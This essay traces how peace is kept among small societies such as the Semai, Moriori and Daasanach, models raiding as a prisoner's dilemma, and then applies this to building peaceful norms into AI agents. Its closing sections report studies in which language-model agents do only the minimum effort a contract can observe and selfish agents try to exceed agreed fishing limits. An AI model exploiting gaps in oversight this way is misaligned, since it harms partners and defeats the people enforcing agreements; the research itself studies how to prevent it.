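Gentle upbringing alone does not explain Semai peacefulness, because the Waorani were just as affectionate with their children and punished them as little. The Robarcheks attribute the difference between the two peoples to what each believed about the world. The Semai saw themselves as helpless among dangerous spirits, with only the band to protect them, so any quarrel threatened their safety. The Waorani felt able to look after themselves, owed little to anyone outside the immediate family, and blamed every death on a sorcerer. They also had no procedure for settling disputes. The Robarcheks say that this comparison does not explain how either way of life began.

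In *Spotted Doves at War*, Dentan (1999) traces the origin of Semai nonviolence to "a realistic accommodation to a violent political ecology", which supports the skeptics. Bands of five to twenty slavers would surround a Semai settlement, kill adults and carry off the children. The Semai had neither the numbers nor the weapons to strike back at the slavers' home bases. The nearest Malay villages were often friendly, so attacking them would have made things worse. One headman told Dentan that his people never got angry enough to go to war. "How could we?" he said. "We lack the equipment." He said they fled because they could not fight back.

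The Semai also remember a time when they fought. An old headman told Dentan the story of the Sangkiil War, in which the Rawas of Sumatra invaded the Semai hills, probably in the middle or late nineteenth century. In the story, the Semai first ask for mercy because they have no muskets and do not know how to wage war. When the invaders insist, the Semai shoot them with poisoned darts day and night, in the rivers and in their latrines, until the survivors beg for peace. Dentan considers the story, in which one hero turns into a giant carp with a sword for a tail, barely recognizable as history, but he does not doubt that the Semai violently resisted invaders. British officials of the period recorded that Malays dreaded the darts more than rifle bullets. Dentan also notes that the Semai in these histories object to war because they lack the weapons and experience for it, not on principle. Resistance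 held off large invasions but could not stop small slave raids, and the Semai gradually came to flee instead of fight.

This history led Dentan to compare the Semai attitude to learned helplessness, in which people who suffer harm they cannot control become passive and stay passive even when they could act. He adds that the Semai attitude was partly a rational judgment of their position.

Fry (2010), in a review of Dentan's *Overwhelming Terror*, accepts that the argument may be wholly or partly true but thinks it puts too much weight on an external cause. Fry points out that the Semai might have been peaceful before the slavers came, that other aboriginal peoples of the peninsula are peaceful too, and that nonviolent societies exist in places slavers never raided. The last point shows that a people can become nonviolent without slave raids, but not that the Semai did. The peaceful neighbors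 do not help decide whether raids made the Semai peaceful, because slavers raided them as well. No one has a description of Semai life from before the raids, so both accounts remain possible.

Fear of slavers does not explain well why Semai bands did not raid each other. Service's answer, that a stronger power would have punished them, works for the twentieth century. It is less convincing for the nineteenth, when, by Dentan's own account, neither the sultan nor the British had established order in the area. Shared danger may have given the bands a reason to stay on good terms, but it did not unite the Waorani, who raided each other while fighting everyone around them. The assemblies, the sharing of food and the pressure from relatives probably did more to keep the peace among the Semai, whatever first made them avoid fighting outsiders.

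Writers have also disputed what the Semai are like when they do kill. Some of the Semai whom the British had recruited as soldiers told Dentan that they had been "drunk with blood". The biologist E. O. Wilson used the episode in *On Human Nature* (1978), and other writers took it as proof that even the gentlest cultures have an underlying thirst for killing. Robarchek and Dentan (1987), in *Blood drunkenness and the Bloodthirsty Semai*, rejected this reading as scientifically untenable and "culturally slanderous". They used their own field notes and other records to show that Semai life was notably free of violence. According to the Robarcheks' later work, the Semai traditionally drank no alcohol and feared the disorientation that comes with any intoxication, so a man who called himself drunk was probably not describing a pleasure.

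The rebuttal refutes the claim about hidden bloodlust, but it does not show that the Semai are incapable of killing. Dentan's later *Bad Day at Bukit Pekan* (1995) draws on interviews with Semai men who had killed while possessed, and with a man who took part in a massacre of Chinese villagers in 1949, in retaliation for a raid by Chinese communist insurgents. These cases contradict Sponsel's belief that the Semai recruited by the British were the only exception to Semai nonviolence. The massacre also fits Fry's definition of war, because the attackers killed villagers for what other people had done. In *Spotted Doves at War*, Dentan wrote that Semai who suffer "intoxication by blood" become ruthless killers of anyone they meet. He suspected that a people with no tradition of war also has no rules to limit it.

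Killings within Semai society do seem to have been rare. The rate of about 30 per 100,000 a year that critics quote is based on the wrong population. Robarchek and Robarchek reply that the two reported killings came from a population of some 15,000, not from the 300 people in Dentan's study community, and that one of the deaths was the abandonment of a terminally ill person. With the larger population, the rate falls to about 0.6, or 0.3 without the abandonment. Those figures are probably too low, since Dentan is unlikely to have heard of every killing among 15,000 people, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to make the Semai a violent society.

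### The Moriori

Unlike the Semai, who avoided fights they expected to lose, the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand, kept to a ban on killing when they had the numbers to resist. Michael King recounts in his history *Moriori* (1989) that Polynesian settlers reached the islands some centuries before Europeans did. After a period of fighting, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing. Men could still settle a quarrel by dueling with staffs about as thick as a thumb, but they had to stop at first blood. The ban lasted for many generations.

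In 1835 about 900 Māori from two New Zealand tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed with muskets, axes and clubs and began to take possession of the islands, where some 1,600 Moriori lived. The Moriori men met in council, and some of the younger ones argued that Nunuku's law could not have been meant for such a case. The elders replied that the law was a sacred obligation and that the Moriori would lose their standing as a people if they broke it. The council decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands' resources, but the Māori attacked before it could make the offer. They killed more than 200 people and enslaved the rest. Disease and ill-treatment killed most of the survivors, and by 1862 only about 100 Moriori remained.

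Isolation helps explain how an unconditional ban could last so long, because for centuries no one arrived who did not share it. But it can't explain the Moriori's decision in 1835, after the isolation had ended. They outnumbered the invaders, debated whether to fight and chose not to, giving the law as their reason. This is better evidence that a norm can govern conduct against people's own interests than anything in the Semai record. But the ban protected the Moriori only from people who were also bound by it, so it failed against the invaders. Anyone who proposes an unconditional norm for AI agents would have to plan for encounters with those who aren't bound by it.

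One case does not show how often unconditional norms end this way. No one can know whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. Their opponents had muskets and recent experience of war, and Māori tribes that fought back against musket-armed enemies in the same decades also suffered terrible losses. We also can't know whether a law with an exception for invaders would have kept the peace among the Moriori for as long, since people who want to fight can usually find a reason to call someone an invader.

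### The dispute over foragers

The skeptics make a broader claim about hunter-gatherers, whose recent ways of life many scholars use as a guide to the human past. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) tried to measure how much of the killing among hunter-gatherers was war. For each of the 21 nomadic forager societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, they read the earliest good ethnography and listed every killing it described. They recorded the number of killers and victims in each event, how the two sides were related, and the reason for the killing.

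Fry and Söderberg found 148 lethal events in 21 societies. More than half involved only one killer. Almost two-thirds came from accidents, disputes between families, executions within a group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. In 85 percent of the events, killer and victim belonged to the same society. Three societies had no recorded killings, and ten had none with more than one attacker. They concluded that most of the events were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war.

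The Tiwi, who live on two islands off northern Australia, account for 69 of the 148 events, while the other twenty societies average about four each. The figure of 85 percent is also less decisive than it looks, because two bands of the same people can make war on each other under Fry's own definition. Finally, the study counts events rather than deaths. A raid that killed ten people counts the same as a single murder, so war's share of the deaths could be much higher than its share of the events.

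Richard Wrangham and Glowacki had already raised a more basic objection in 2012, in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*. They argued that foragers who live among farmers or under a state reveal little about how foragers behave toward equals, and that researchers should look at foragers whose neighbors were also foragers. Among those groups they found raids and ambushes. Fry and Söderberg's sample includes three peoples on Glowacki's list of enclaved peoples, the !Kung, the Hadza and the Mbuti, as well as the Copper Inuit, who were isolated. Azar Gat made a similar argument in 2015 using Aboriginal Australia, a continent of hunter-gatherers without farmers or states, where early observers described a good deal of deadly fighting between groups. He also complained that sorting killings into homicide, feud and war distracts from how many people died by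 violence.

The skeptics' numbers also have weaknesses. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2009 that war had caused about 14 percent of deaths in a set of forager populations drawn from ethnography and archaeology. Fry answered that the war deaths among one of those peoples, the Aché of Paraguay, were killings by Paraguayan settlers, so they are evidence of colonial violence and not of war among foragers. A recent study also failed to support the idea that small societies fought more brutally. Basava (2022), in *The cultural evolution of warfare practices*, coded a global sample of past societies and found no clear relationship between a society's complexity and how indiscriminately it killed its enemies. That result concerns how people treated enemies, not how many died, so it neither supports nor undermines Keeley's estimates of death rates.

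The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fry and Söderberg show that most recorded killings in these bands were personal, which is evidence against war being universal among foragers. Wrangham, Glowacki and Gat show that many foragers fought when they lived near their equals, so enclaved bands are weak evidence that foragers are naturally peaceful. Both findings can be true, and together they leave very few forager societies known to have lived beside equals without making war.

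### The cases that remain

Fry and his colleagues can answer that several of their main examples were neither weak nor remote. The five Iroquois nations lived side by side and, after forming their League, became one of the most feared military powers in northeastern North America. Each could have attacked another member, and fear of a stronger neighbor can't explain why they stopped fighting one another. The Swiss cantons were known across Europe for their soldiers. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, Sweden had the larger population and a reason to fight, yet it negotiated. Weakness could explain Norway's restraint but not Sweden's, since Sweden was the stronger side.

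These examples give Fry only limited support, because none of them was a nonwarring society. The Iroquois waged long wars on peoples outside the League, and the Swiss cantons fought a short civil war as late as 1847. The examples refute the claim that only weak or remote societies live in peace with their neighbors, but they don't make the Hadza or the Copper Inuit good evidence that values alone keep a people from war. They also don't rule out that neighbors kept the peace because they feared each other. *The Possibilities of Violence and the Skills to Avoid It* (2014) argues that Micronesians deliberately use their capacity for organized violence to maintain peace, and well-armed neighbors such as the Iroquois nations may have done the same.

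The Xingu peoples are a partial counterexample to this view. Their villages are close together and no one people dominates the rest, so neither isolation nor subordination among themselves explains their peace, although the Brazilian government bases that Vanzolini discusses may have helped to make it last. The Semai are still an example of peace within a society, but not of principled restraint toward outsiders. The Moriori did keep to a principle of restraint toward outsiders, after isolation had protected it for centuries.

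The Waorani may be the most useful case because they largely gave up raiding in the 1960s even though, as Robarchek and Robarchek insist, nobody conquered or coerced them. There were never more than half a dozen missionaries, all but one of them women, and the state had little military or political control in the region. But most Waorani also became dependent on outsiders. They moved onto a reserve covering less than a tenth of their old territory and came to rely on mission airplanes for medical care and supplies. Some bands stayed off the reserve, and in 1987 one of these bands speared a bishop and a nun to death.

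## The view that peace is an agreement that must be enforced and repaired

Before the missionaries arrived, Waorani groups had tried to end their feuds on their own. One group would invite another to a drinking feast, where both sides promised to give up their vendetta. Often a few hotheads ambushed the guests on their way home. Glowacki takes this account from the Robarcheks because it fits his explanation of why peace is hard to make. Most people on both sides of a feud may want it to end, but their promise is unlikely to hold unless each side can stop its own members from breaking it and can make amends when someone does. He calls peace an invention, as Mead did war. In his view, values keep the peace mainly when they take the form of rules that people are willing to enforce.

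### Who gains from a raid and who pays for it

Glowacki's argument is about small societies whose leaders can't give orders, and it starts with how little risk raiders face. Among the Waorani, researchers found no memory of Waorani victims killing or even seriously injuring a raider.

Raiders often gain a good deal. Almost every society gives warriors status, and raiders may also take livestock, goods or captives. In the few societies where researchers have measured it, warriors usually had better chances of marrying and having children, though the Waorani may be an exception. Some young men raid for the excitement.

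Most of the harm falls on people other than the raiders. The victims' relatives rarely know who the attackers were, so they take revenge on any member of the raiders' group. People visit and trade less, and they abandon good land near the border. During Glowacki's fieldwork in East Africa, residents of one settlement left their sorghum to spoil just before the harvest because they feared a large raid by the Turkana, a neighboring herding people.

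One person can therefore start a war that almost nobody else wants. A war can even start unintentionally, because when a visitor dies by accident, his relatives may mistake the death for an attack. Some people who stay at home also have reasons to encourage the fighting. Elders among East African herders often receive a share of captured livestock, and women in many small societies mock men who refuse to fight. Glowacki knew one elder whom aid organizations regarded as an advocate of peace. Several times, the man urged his people to attack their neighbors soon after he came home from a peace meeting, and he died leading a raid.

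### The prisoner's dilemma

Glowacki models this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose that two groups, A and B, can each keep the peace or raid, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | B keeps the peace | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
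| A raids | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by holding back. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back. Raiding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. If they meet only once, both raid and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

Repeated meetings can change this, because each group can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each keeps the peace until the other raids, and raids at every meeting after that. Let *d* be how much a group values the next meeting compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is lower if the group is impatient or doubts that there will be a next meeting. Lasting peace is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A surprise raid brings 5 once and 1 at every later meeting, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Peace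 is worth at least as much as the raid when *d* is 1/2 or more.

For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from raiding a peaceful neighbor, R the payoff from mutual peace and P the payoff from mutual raiding. More loot raises the threshold, and a more valuable peace lowers it.

Passing the threshold makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each group expects the other to raid, neither gains by stopping alone, however much it values the future. People also make mistakes, and under an unforgiving strategy one accident would end the peace permanently. Groups therefore need a way to restore peace after a killing, and much of Glowacki's account explains how they do this.

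### What a fine has to achieve

The game treats each group as a single player, but in these societies individuals decide whether to raid. In an illustrative group of 50 people, one man raids and gains 3 in loot and status. The group then loses 10 to revenge and lost trade, spread evenly among its members. The group is 7 worse off overall, but the raider's share of the loss is only 10/50, or 0.2, so he comes out 2.8 ahead while each of the other 49 loses 0.2. The threat of retaliation, which keeps the peace in the repeated game, therefore has little effect on the person who decides whether to break it.

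A fine from his own side can change his decision. If the chance of catching him is *p* and the fine is *F*, he no longer gains from the raid once *p* × *F* is more than 2.8. The fine must exceed 2.8 if his people always catch him, 5.6 if they have an even chance, and 14 if they have a one-in-five chance. That last figure is more than the whole group lost from the raid. Few herding families could pay that much, and a man facing a heavy penalty can go to live with another group. Small societies therefore probably depend more on finding out who did it than on severe punishment. Their members are well placed to find out, since neighbors can see who was away and who came home with new cattle. Glowacki observed that raiders took great care to hide their plans from the rest of their community, in case others forbade the raid or punished them for it.

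Someone also has to impose the fine. Preventing the raid would spare the other 49 people a total loss of 9.8, but only 0.2 each. Anyone who expects to lose more than that by confronting an armed young man will prefer to leave the job to others. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because people free ride on others' efforts to punish wrongdoing.

Even a group of mostly peaceful people may attack its neighbors. If each of 100 people independently has a 1 percent chance of attacking a neighboring group in a given season, the chance of at least one attack is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100). If each person's chance were 0.1 percent, the group's would still be nearly 10 percent. Bringing the group's chance below 5 percent would require reducing each person's to about 1 in 2,000.

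Real people don't act independently. Young men recruit each other, so there may be fewer but larger raids, and Glowacki heard of several planned raids that didn't happen because too few men joined. Still, the calculation shows why good average character doesn't reliably keep the peace. The same would be true of a population of AI agents if any one of them could start a conflict among the rest, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding about AI.

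### What a lasting peace requires

Peace begins with the ability to meet strangers without attacking them or running away. Chimpanzees mostly lack this ability, while bonobos have it to a degree. But at one reserve in the Congo, 34 percent of 92 meetings between bonobo groups involved physical aggression, and 15 percent left at least one animal injured.

People also need a reason to seek contact. The ethnographer Douglas Oliver thought that periods of peace on Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands chain, probably lasted because each side badly wanted what the other had to offer. Groups gain more such reasons as they come to rely on distant materials, specialized tools or one another's rituals.

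Norms then make strangers predictable. If both groups have a norm against attacking visitors, a traveler can estimate the risk of a visit without knowing anyone there. The norm also limits the damage when somebody breaks it. If the attacker's group punishes him, the victim's group can treat the attack as one man's offense rather than his group's new policy. Glowacki differs most from Fry and Sponsel on this point. They stress that people in peaceful societies find violence wrong or ugly, whereas in his account a norm has to change the consequences an attacker can expect.

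The Daasanach, herders of southwest Ethiopia, show how a community can restrain its own members. Daasanach men belong to age-sets, groups of men of similar age with authority over their members. The anthropologist Toru Sagawa reported in 2010 that when about 150 young Daasanach planned to go to war, the remaining age-sets beat the youngest men with sticks until they gave up the plan. Age-sets also help with the free-rider problem, because one man's offense damages the reputation of all his age-mates, which gives each of them a reason to stop him.

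Most small societies have milder sanctions. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, report that people who break norms usually face gossip, criticism or avoidance. Fines are less common, though the Enga of Papua New Guinea impose them for serious offenses. People also benefit from a good reputation. Among the Martu of Australia, hunters who shared more meat had more partners to cooperate with. But in East Africa, men who led raids had more friends than men who didn't. Reputation reinforces whatever a community admires, so it protects peace only where people already disapprove of raiding.

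After a killing, the victim's relatives usually expect restitution, which may be livestock, blankets, money or even a person, depending on the society. At one Enga ceremony for a death, people slaughtered about 100 pigs and distributed money. The two sides have to agree on the amount, and negotiating it can start a new quarrel. The Kalinga of the Philippines often accepted payment and then killed someone in revenge anyway. Some groups went further to prevent retaliation. The Curripaco of the northwest Amazon executed one of their own kinsmen for killing an outsider, and an elder of the Arbore in Ethiopia said he had handed over "one of our sons" to be killed by the other side.

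The injured group learns from public rituals what to expect in future. In the Andaman Islands, the party that was ready to forgive danced into the other's camp making threatening gestures, and the two sides then exchanged weapons. The Arbore and their neighbors blunt their spears, break them and bury the pieces. Many people from both groups watch these ceremonies, so nobody can later claim not to have known about the agreement. How much a group gives up varies greatly, however. A group that executes its own kinsman gives up far more than one that buries a few spears but also owns rifles, and it shows that it will punish an attacker.

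Outsiders can help the two sides agree. The Wanggulam of western New Guinea had nobody to help them settle the size of a payment when they quarreled, and the anthropologist Anton Ploeg thought it almost impossible for them to end a dispute. Mediators in small societies help with the terms but seldom punish anyone, and each group has to control its own members. Leaders can help settle the terms and control the members, and a few peoples, such as the Cheyenne and the Kalinga, had recognized peace leaders.

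The same organization that helps a society enforce peace also helps it wage war, which Glowacki calls the ironic logic of peace. An age-set that can stop 150 young men from marching to war can also send them, and a strong group identity makes it easier both to hold outsiders to a rule and to mobilize against them. He therefore expects more organized societies to be capable of both firmer peace and more destructive war.

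### The Daasanach and the Hamar in 2011

Glowacki illustrates his argument with several months of events among herding peoples on the border between Ethiopia and Kenya. In the spring of 2011, an Ethiopian organization held a peace meeting over several days, where the Daasanach, Hamar and Nyangatom agreed to reconcile. The Turkana were not part of the agreement. In early August, Daasanach killed 12 Turkana, most of them women, and the clashes brought the death toll to 33.

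Relations between the Daasanach and the Hamar were good at the time. Drought had brought their herds together along the border, and people visited and traded with little fear. When disputes began, the government held a meeting on August 21–23 where both sides buried weapons. An official told them that offenders would go to prison as individuals, although custom required their communities to settle such matters with livestock.

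At another meeting, on August 30 and 31, the participants held a full ritual. They slaughtered sheep and poured the blood into holes in the ground. They buried the intestines, which people would normally eat, as a sign that neither side was hungry for revenge. Elders from each people hung fat from the other's sheep around one another's necks, and they washed in water and milk. Elders on both sides promised to punish any young man who did not listen. A federal official complained that families still honored men who killed.

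The next meeting, in early September, broke down over who owned the grazing land. Young Hamar men picked up their rifles, and officials had to intervene. The elders sent the youths of both groups away but still could not agree. On September 17, while the two peoples were watering their cattle together, a Daasanach man arrived, shot a Hamar man dead and fled into the forest. The herds separated and did not graze together again. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach man who was tending cattle.

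Two rituals and repeated promises of punishment had not prevented either killing. In Glowacki's account of the week between them, nobody arrests the gunman, fines his relatives or pays the victim's family. The official may have made this worse in August by announcing that the two peoples were to give up compensation in favor of prison. A prison sentence requires someone to catch the killer, and it gives the victim's relatives nothing.

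The case doesn't prove that enforcement would have worked. The two peoples were also in a drought and had an unsettled dispute over land, and no ritual or fine would have resolved either. Even a strong age-set would have had trouble preventing this killing, because a lone gunman may tell nobody, whereas a raid by 150 men takes planning that others can discover and stop.

### Whether institutions reduce killing

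Ambitious Enga leaders sometimes used war to hold back a rival group by burning its schools or destroying its coffee gardens. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner and her Enga colleague Nitze Pupu reported in 2012 that these wars became much deadlier after shotguns and assault rifles spread around 1990, and that the Enga later reduced the fighting with the help of compensation and customary courts. Disarmament can't explain the decline, because the weapons were still there. But many Enga were also weary of two decades of heavy losses, so the courts may not fully explain it either.

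An earlier peace among the Enga is harder to attribute to courts. One man recalled that Australian officials arrived with beads, salt and steel axes, and people stopped fighting to avoid losing the source of these goods. Glowacki finds overwhelming evidence that fighting between small societies usually falls sharply after contact with a state, though states themselves often used violence. Several older Tiwi men in Australia considered it a blessing that the government had ended sneak attacks in 1912. But states bring police, courts, trade goods, new beliefs and new careers at about the same time. In the Bokondini area of New Guinea, young men who could no longer become prominent through war may have sought prestige as mission preachers. A drop in killing after contact therefore doesn't show how much enforcement contributed. Fry and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this either, because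 institutions were not significantly stronger in their peace systems.

The psychologist Robin Dunbar, in *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* (2022), examined how group size affects conflict. Larger groups have more quarrels. The !Kung of the Kalahari had a serious dispute every two or three weeks when 100 to 150 people camped at a large waterhole, but only one every three or four months at waterholes with 30 to 50 people. Disputes were therefore roughly six times as frequent when about three times as many people camped together.

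Dunbar compared the share of adult deaths due to violence in 25 small societies. Among the 11 hunter-gatherer societies, it rose by 0.774 percentage points for each additional person in the camp. His equation gives about 23 percent for a camp of 30 and 39 percent for a camp of 50, though in his discussion he puts the latter figure nearer to half. Among the 14 farming societies, violence did not keep rising as villages grew. The larger villages more often had men's clubs, recognized leaders, feasts and other bonding activities, and he concludes that such customs allowed people to live in larger groups.

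The statistical evidence for this is weak. The curve for the farmers has six coefficients for 14 societies and is not statistically significant (p = 0.131). A separate set of homicide rates produced a significant curve for farming peoples, but the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.047 when Dunbar left out five peoples of the North American Plains who spent much of the year hunting in small bands. He also tested whether the customs were more common in larger villages, but not whether villages with them had fewer killings than villages of the same size without them. Most of his figures combine murders within a community with deaths in war.

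The study is not direct evidence for Glowacki's view, because Dunbar deliberately left out laws, punishment and policing. He thinks punishment comes too late to prevent the stress of a quarrel and can cause resentment. He also thinks a sense of obligation works better in small communities. The Hutterites, a Christian group who live in farming colonies, split a colony when it grows much beyond 150 people because they believe a larger one would need laws and police.

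People add enforcement when they have to live in larger groups. The Blackfoot of the Plains spent most of the year in small bands but gathered in camps of more than 1,000 for the spring buffalo hunt. The band chiefs then formed a council, chose one chief to regulate the hunt and appointed senior warriors as police. Anyone who quarreled had to go into a tipi for a calming ritual with a sacred pipe. Obligation was apparently enough to keep the peace in the bands but not in the camp, although Dunbar gives no figures for how many killings the police prevented.

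### Trade and marriage between groups

*The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026), the most recent synthesis of this research, reviews friendly relations with outsiders and separates what gives people a reason to cooperate from what keeps them cooperating. In Grueter's account, trade, intermarriage and defense against a common enemy provide the reason, while norms, institutions and reputation sustain cooperation by making it less worthwhile to exploit a partner. Grueter treats making peace again after a conflict as a separate ability, which other primates almost entirely lack.

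The evidence on trade is mixed. In a cross-cultural comparison, Grueter and Douglas White found less conflict between communities that traded more food with each other. Modern countries that trade with each other also fight less. But one study of modern states found that openness to trade with many countries can increase the chance of war, because no single partner is indispensable. Another source reports that disputes turn into war more often between trading partners than between countries with little trade. The Turkana negotiate periods of peace in which they share pasture and water with their neighbors, but the peace usually doesn't last long.

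Need doesn't reliably make people generous to outsiders either. Carol Ember and colleagues found in a study of 98 societies that people exposed to food-destroying disasters were more likely to share customarily with other households, but not with people outside their community. Grueter adds that those who most need help are often the least able to return it later, so a relationship can fail when it is most needed.

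The threshold from the repeated game suggests one reason for the mixed results. Trade makes peace more valuable, but it also makes a neighbor richer and so more rewarding to rob. Suppose trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 4. If nothing else changes, the groups need to value the future at only 1/4 instead of 1/2. But if the payoff from a surprise raid also rises from 5 to 7, the threshold returns to 1/2, and peace is no easier to sustain than it was before trade. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately in small societies.

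Intermarriage has a similarly uneven record. The Xingu villages appear to show that people hesitate to attack their in-laws, but Keeley observed that many societies marry the people they fight. Marriage brings families into closer contact, which gives them more to quarrel about as well as more reasons to make up. In Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, regions with fewer marriages between ethnic or religious groups have had more violent conflict, but the studies can't establish whether intermarriage prevented violence or hostility discouraged intermarriage. In a multiethnic village in Bolivia, interethnic couples connected the groups socially but had mixed effects on what the groups thought of each other.

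Grueter concludes that these factors correlate with peace but that nobody has established what causes what. He expects trade and trust to reinforce each other once some tolerance exists. He also predicts that peace will last longer where groups have several kinds of tie and where they can enforce their norms. The prediction about ties could be wrong. If an extra tie mostly gives people one more thing to fight over, peace should last no longer between groups with several kinds of tie than between groups with one.

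### Objections to the model

In one of the commentaries published with Glowacki's article, Ilan Fischer, Shacked Avrashi and Lior Savranevski object to its use of the prisoner's dilemma. That game is only one of 78 basic games that two players with two options each can face, and they cite work suggesting that it is uncommon in real life. They propose a simpler rule, that people cooperate when they think the other side is likely enough to make the same choice they do. With the payoffs in the table above, a player would need to put that likelihood above 5/7, or about 71 percent, to cooperate.

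Glowacki acknowledges that another game may fit a given conflict better, and his argument doesn't depend on this particular game. Its main premise is that one person can benefit while the rest of the group is harmed. Fischer's rule doesn't address this problem, because even if two neighboring groups were alike in every way, a raider would still gain while the rest of his group suffered.

Robert Böhm and Simon Columbus point to experiments on how people treat other groups. When participants can help their own group only by harming another, many do, which researchers have taken as a sign of hostility. But most prefer to help their own group without hurting anyone when they can. When they can also help both groups at once, about half of what they would have given to their own group alone goes to the joint benefit instead. Most people may therefore not need threats to stay peaceful. Sanctions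 are still needed, however, because in Glowacki's account a small minority is enough to start a war.

Stephanie Brown and colleagues would rely less on coercion. They ask how a society can replace norms that reward aggression, and suggest starting with activities in which people from both sides help each other toward a common goal. Glowacki illustrates how well shared interests can work with some ant species, in which separate nests exchange workers and food without fighting. The workers can't reproduce, so none of them can profit from a conflict at the expense of its colony. Human groups can bring their members' interests closer, but some conflict of interest will remain as long as raiders receive status and cattle of their own.

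Michael Antony doubts that peace requires much interdependence. Two groups might enforce a rule against raiding simply because they want to be left alone. The dispute is partly about words, since Glowacki reserves "peace" for groups in regular and friendly contact. But Antony's case matters in practice, because neighbors could agree not to attack each other without first trading or becoming friends.

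Agustín Fuentes, Nam Kim and Marc Kissel accept much of Glowacki's argument but think that an account based on costs and benefits leaves out what people believe. Men may go to war because they are convinced that their community is in danger or owes its dead revenge, rather than because they expect cattle or admiration. Glowacki could count a duty to the dead as one of the raider's gains. But if every motive counts as a gain, the model can explain any raid afterward but can't predict one. To test the model, a researcher would have to measure, before a raid, what the raiders expect to gain, and then see whether a fine large enough to outweigh that gain keeps them at home.

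## The case for writing peaceful norms into AI agents

Fines, age-sets and mediators restrain people whose neighbors can find out what they did. An AI agent may work for hours unobserved, deal with parties it will never meet again, and face situations no rule covers. This is the main reason to put peaceful norms into the agent itself, and the anthropology gives some support for doing so. Norms against war ranked first among the features of peace systems that Fry and colleagues compared, though ethnographers may have inferred some of those norms from the peace itself. The Moriori kept their ban on killing even when breaking it might have saved them.

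### What rules around an agent can't reach

A contract can respond only to what its enforcers can observe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal argument on this limit. In its example, two firms send AI agents to write software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can measure effort, each agent does the least that the contract allows.

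In the formal version, a contract language divides all possible situations into cells. A contract can't distinguish between situations in the same cell, so one rule has to cover them all. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best for the group in every situation it contains. Suppose a quick review is best for routine software changes and a slow review is best for risky ones. If both kinds of change fall in the same cell, any rule about reviews will be wrong for one of them.

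The theorem concerns the gap between the best total the group could achieve and the best total that self-interested agents reach when none of them can gain by changing its own action alone. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap is above zero on average for every contract the language can express. The proof assumes that every contract leaves some situations where self-interested agents will not settle on the group's best outcome. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the theorem's force depends on whether real contracts satisfy it. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem fails where a contract can cover everything, but they consider such settings unrealistic.

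Their remedy is an agent that cares about others, maximizing its own payoff plus λ times the group's total. A selfish agent has a λ of zero. In the earlier illustrative raiding game, mutual peace gave each side 3, a lone raider got 5 and its victim 0, and mutual raiding gave each side 1. Against a peaceful neighbor, the agent values peace at 3 + 6λ and raiding at 5 + 5λ, so it keeps the peace if λ is at least 2. Against a raider, it values peace at 5λ and raiding at 1 + 2λ, so a λ of 1/3 is enough. An agent with a λ of 2 therefore never raids, even without fines, but it keeps getting 0 from a neighbor that always raids.

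Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models in two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in which the pair does best when both players cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does poorly. For each action, the agents also chose high or low effort, which no contract could cover. Agents told to maximize their own payoff averaged 38.9 percent on a measure of joint efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma, even when software enforced the contract, while agents told to maximize the group's total averaged 99.9 percent. When the effort choice was removed, the gap shrank from about 60 points to 16 and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that this choice caused most of the loss. In a fishing simulation, selfish agents tried to exceed the agreed catch in 28.2 percent of rounds, although the software cut every catch back to the limit.

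Agents told to maximize the group's total unsurprisingly did so. The results for agents that received neither instruction are more informative. They averaged only 9.2 percent in the prisoner's dilemma with no contract, but 88.7 percent when they discussed and ratified an agreement that they knew nobody would enforce. That is more than twice what the selfish agents achieved under enforcement. A norm that agents adopt together can apparently change what they do without enforcement, at least in a single round of a simple game.

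An agent that maximizes the group's total welfare can still violate a norm against aggression, because it would attack one party whenever the others gained more than the victim lost. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing total welfare can be unfair, and they chose games in which the problem doesn't arise. *AI should be a good citizen not just a good assistant* argues for giving AI systems prosocial drives, and compares such systems to a city planner who mentions flood risk without being asked. A norm against aggression demands less than prosocial drives do and is easier to test, because a tester can look for forbidden acts without listing all the good an agent might have done.

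### A grammar for norms

*A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, breaks down the statements that guide conduct in a community. A full statement has five parts: who it applies to, whether they may, must or must not do something, which act it concerns, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't comply. "Hosts greet visiting chiefs with a speech when they arrive" is a shared strategy, because it has only a who, an act and a condition. Adding "must" before "greet" makes it a norm. If hosts who fail to do so owe the visitors a necklace, it is a rule. The penalty requires a further norm or rule that gives somebody the job of collecting the necklace.

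Developers can use the grammar to test whether they can specify a norm. They try to fill in the first four parts, then have two graders judge, from the same record of an agent's actions, whether the agent broke the norm. If the graders often disagree, at least one part is too vague. The fifth part usually depends on people or software outside the agent.

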